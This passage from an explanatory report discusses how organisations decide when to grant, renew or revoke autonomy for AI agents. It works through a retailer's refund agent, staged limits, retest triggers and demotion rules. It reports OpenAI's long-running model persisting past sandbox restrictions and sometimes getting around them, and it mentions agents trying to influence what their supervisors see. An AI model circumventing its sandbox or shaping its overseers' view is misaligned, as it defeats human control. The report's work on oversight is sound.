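| Type of refund | Proposals | Corrected | Error rate at 80% caught | Error rate at 30% caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single damaged item | 3,000 | 10 | 0.4% | 1.1% |
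| Part of an order | 1,000 | 30 | 3.8% | 10% |

Splitting the refunds by type removes the disagreement. Damaged-item claims stay below 2.3 percent at both catch rates, so the agent could start paying them by itself. Part-order refunds stay above 2.3 percent, so they still need approval. But a catch rate measured on all refunds may not hold for each type, because a wrong discount is harder to spot than a wrong item, so the retailer should seed errors in both types of refund.

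It should also choose the types before it sees the results. A team that divides a log by product, price, region and day of the week will probably find some group in which a poor agent did well by chance.

Based on average losses alone, reviewing a damaged-item claim would pay for itself only if the claim exceeded $450. The retailer should start with a much lower cap on unreviewed claims, such as $50, because the averages leave out organised fraud. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* includes staged value limits among the conditions a promotion policy may set. The retailer could raise the cap in steps and treat each step as a new promotion.

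### Why pilot results may not carry over

In the log, every payment the agent proposed waited for a person to review it. If the agent tried the same refund twice, a reviewer would see the duplicate in the queue. If a reply was confusing, an employee could fix it before the customer wrote back. A good record of proposals is therefore incomplete evidence that the agent can handle unreviewed payments. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* makes a similar point about trading, that evidence of good analysis does not establish that an agent can safely execute trades by itself.

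The remedy is a small unsupervised trial. The retailer receives about 750 damaged-item claims a week. It could let the agent pay a random tenth of those under $50 without prior approval and have employees check all of them afterwards. The agent would make at most 75 of these payments a week, so the retailer could lose no more than $3,750 even if every one was wrong. Because the selection is random, the team can compare these claims with similar ones that still went through approval.

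Pilots also tend to start with easy cases, as official guidance recommends. If the retailer began with kitchen appliances, four good weeks would be weak evidence about clothing, where customers dispute size and wear. The promotion should cover only the types of case in the evidence, and any new type of case, language or country should start with approval.

Attackers are a harder problem because they respond to the change. During the pilot, a fraudulent claim had to get past an employee, and few people outside the company may have known about the agent. Once the agent pays claims by itself, tricking it is worth more. A pilot with no large attacks is weak evidence that they will be rare afterwards. Even if they arrived on average once every 37 weeks, the retailer would have about a 90 percent chance of seeing none in four weeks.

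Before the promotion, the retailer should repeat its adversarial tests with the agent able to pay claims itself, since payments went through an employee in the earlier tests. More weeks of ordinary claims would not be enough to decide whether to promote the agent. The retailer should also keep the daily limit and set an alert for clusters of claims that are just below the cap or have nearly identical wording.

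A model update can make old evidence misleading. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model trained to work for long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction in their sandbox, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it. Tests with the earlier models were therefore weaker evidence of the sandbox's security than they had seemed.

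The retailer should keep the agent on one model version where the supplier allows it and record the version with every result. When a new version arrives, the old one can stay in use while the new one handles the same requests in a shadow run. If the supplier withdraws the old version before the tests are complete, employees can go back to handling the payments themselves until they are.

The last problem is that retesting an agent until it passes makes a lucky promotion more likely. Suppose the gate allows at most 15 errors in 1,000 independently checked cases. An agent whose true error rate is exactly at the break-even point has about a 4 percent chance of passing. If the retailer repeats the test each week on new cases and promotes the agent the first time it passes, the chance of promotion within eight weeks rises to about 29 percent.

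The simplest remedy is to set the test date in advance and run the test once. If the retailer wants eight attempts, it can allow at most 11 errors in each, which lowers the total chance of a lucky pass to about 2.5 percent. An agent with a true error rate of 1 percent would still pass about 70 percent of the weekly tests, so it would usually pass within a few weeks.

With the date and the limits fixed in advance, the retailer's gate might read:

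At the end of week eight, a second employee will check a random sample of 1,000 damaged-item claims handled by the current model version. The agent may then pay these claims up to $50 without approval if at most 15 of its refunds were wrong, no draft revealed another customer's details, and every attempt to exceed the cap or the daily limit failed. The head of customer service must sign the change.

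The retailer may learn during the pilot that it chose a poor measure for the gate. It should then change the gate, record the reason, and collect new cases for the revised test.

### When a rationale expires

An agent that has passed its gate can later lose the basis for its promotion even if it makes no mistakes. Hsu and colleagues therefore give each reliability record a validity period and a list of invalidation triggers, which are changes or events that end its validity. In their two worked examples, a coding agent and an agent that sorts financial crime alerts, the record lasts one month or until a material change, whichever comes first.

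The changes that would ordinarily void a record include:

- use in a new setting
- a more consequential class of action
- removal of a critical control
- a change of owner or access
- new routes by which agents can delegate to each other
- a new model or harness that could alter the tested behaviour

For the refund agent, a tool that issues store credit would belong on the list, as would a decision to stop logging tool calls.

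The draft describes how this might work for a hypothetical bank's payment agent. The supplier releases a new model version, which matches an entry on the list. The bank's system suspends the record until someone has retested the agent, and the governance committee sees the change in its inventory the same day. Hsu and colleagues say the next step is to compile such records for real deployments. One open research question they list is which changes need a full retest and which need only a partial one.

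IMDA suggests a rough way to sort changes to an agent by the review they need. A refined prompt may need only a light review, while a new model version or a change in autonomy may need a full one. A critical change that affects high-stakes decisions may call for an immediate reassessment of risk. IMDA also names external triggers for review, such as new regulation or a change in the business. Liu and colleagues propose that users reassess the agent after any change in its capabilities, tools or context.

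A change labeled "minor" can have large effects. Adding "be generous to upset customers" to the refund agent's prompt takes a few seconds but may change many payments. The retailer could run a fixed set of old cases after every edit and order a full review when the outcomes change.

A list of triggers works only if someone notices the change. A supplier may alter a hosted model without announcing it, or customers may gradually start making different kinds of claim. An end date catches some of these changes because it forces a review even when nothing appears to have happened. Hsu and colleagues mention a stricter version in which a record lapses after a set number of days unless the organisation renews it with fresh information. They accept that some risk remains between checks.

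Short renewal periods are expensive, however. Checking 1,000 cases every month would cost the retailer $1,500, which is about half of what it would save by removing approval from every refund, and more than half of what it would save by removing approval only from small ones. A weekly audit of 100 unsupervised payments costs about $650 a month and produces more than 400 checked cases, so the retailer could use it as evidence for renewal and to detect problems between renewals. An agent that only drafts replies could reasonably have a longer period.

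The World Economic Forum combines scheduled reviews with reviews triggered by incidents, new tools and signs that the agent's behaviour is drifting. If the organisation decides not to renew, it should retire the agent by revoking its credentials, closing its automated connections and assigning its work to a person or another system. Otherwise the retailer could be left with a working payment key that no one monitors.

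### Fast demotion and slow promotion

In *The Digital Apprentice*, a person must authorise promotion, but the system lowers a skill's level automatically when quality falls. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* uses a circuit breaker for each category of fault, which demotes the agent if too many attempts fail within a set time. Frequent human overrides also trigger a review. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* also states that demotion may appropriately be faster than promotion, but leaves experiments with such transitions to future work.

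The cost of each mistake supports this asymmetry. If the retailer needlessly puts a good agent with a 1.25 percent error rate back under approval, it loses $700 a week. If it leaves an agent unsupervised after its error rate has risen to 10 percent, it loses $4,900 a week more than it would with attentive reviewers. A fraud campaign could cost far more. Waiting another four weeks before promoting a good agent costs at most $2,800, which the retailer can plan for.

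But a very sensitive rule will often demote an agent that has done nothing unusual. Suppose the retailer checks 100 unsupervised payments a week.

| Errors that trigger demotion | False alarm each week, true error rate 1.25% | Chance of detection each week, true error rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 13% | 88% |
| 5 or more | Under 1% | 56% |

The stricter rule would wrongly demote a good agent about once every eight weeks. The looser rule would do so about once every two years, but it could miss a serious decline for a week or two. A larger audit would improve both figures but cost more.

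Frequent demotions also cause harm. Returning every refund to the approval queue creates 50 hours of work a week, and after a few months without approving refunds, the retailer may have nobody free or trained to do it. Someone who wanted to disrupt the retailer could trigger the demotion by sending a burst of false claims. Employees may also stop reporting small incidents if each report adds to their workload.

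Hysteresis can reduce needless switching between autonomy levels by requiring better results for promotion to a level than for staying there. Results between the two thresholds leave the agent's level unchanged. A cool-down, which is a minimum wait before the agent can try for promotion again, can also reduce switching. Neither measure should delay the response to a serious violation.

How quickly the refund agent's autonomy is reduced should depend on the signal. A payment above the cap, or a reply containing another customer's address, should stop the affected tool at once, because either event means a control has failed. An automatic stop does little harm, since refunds can be delayed. The World Economic Forum similarly calls for immediate containment if an agent accumulates unusual data or credentials or tries to influence what its supervisors see. The response to a moderate rise in ordinary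 errors can wait for a second sample.

The retailer need not restart the agent automatically after an automatic stop. It should find the cause first, since error counts may fall simply because the agent is no longer handling the cases it got wrong. It also can't rely on overrides to show when to lower the agent's autonomy if its reviewers have stopped paying attention.

### Two revisions in practice

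Few organisations have published what happened when they changed an agent's autonomy. OpenAI gave its long-running model limited, monitored access inside the company, found behaviour that its existing tests had missed, and then paused access. In some cases each step looked acceptable, but the sequence led to an outcome that a person would not have approved.

It then turned the observed failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions instead of one action at a time. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. Users also gained a clearer view of what the model had done.

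Before restoring limited internal access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It says the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones. On 20 July 2026, several weeks after it began restoring access, the company reported that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. It had made their first version deliberately cautious and was adjusting it to interrupt users less.

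This is a real demotion followed by a partial promotion, but the published evidence for the promotion is thin. OpenAI judged its own system and gave no counts, so outsiders cannot calculate a catch rate. The replays did not always reproduce the original behaviour, because the model's actions vary and the company could not reconstruct every environment perfectly. Replaying old failures also tests the safeguards only against problems the company already knows about. Finding a new kind of failure would require monitoring, as it did for the first ones.

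Singapore's Government Technology Agency at first limited its coding assistants to its own staff and has expanded access gradually. According to IMDA's case study, the agency added Claude Code in April 2026. During the first phase, it built central logging, tried out a controlled route to outside tools, and had testers attack the safeguards.

By May 2026 the second phase was beginning. The agency planned to admit developers from other government agencies, then vendors and contractors. It would give its own developers access to outside tools before the rest of government, starting with the design service Figma and adding others according to demand and risk. Adding users and tools in separate steps gives the agency a better chance of finding out which change caused a new problem.

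During the first phase, users found constant approval requests tiring, so the agency let them run the assistants in the operating system's sandbox, where some commands need no approval. This gave the assistants more autonomy within a firmer technical boundary. The agency also simplified the setup for outside tools, which developers had found cumbersome, and fixed problems with network settings.

The case study reports these lessons but gives no error rates, incident counts, productivity figures or numerical condition for starting the second phase. It is good evidence that a large organisation can expand access in stages, but it does little to show that the timing was right.

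In another case from IMDA's framework, employees at Stability Solutions vet messages from outsiders before they reach Howard, the company's public-facing agent. The company expects this control to become unnecessary as Howard grows safer and more reliable, but the case study does not specify what result would justify removing it and giving Howard more autonomy. Stability could set that condition now, for example by counting the hostile messages its employees stop and testing whether Howard resists the same messages without their help.
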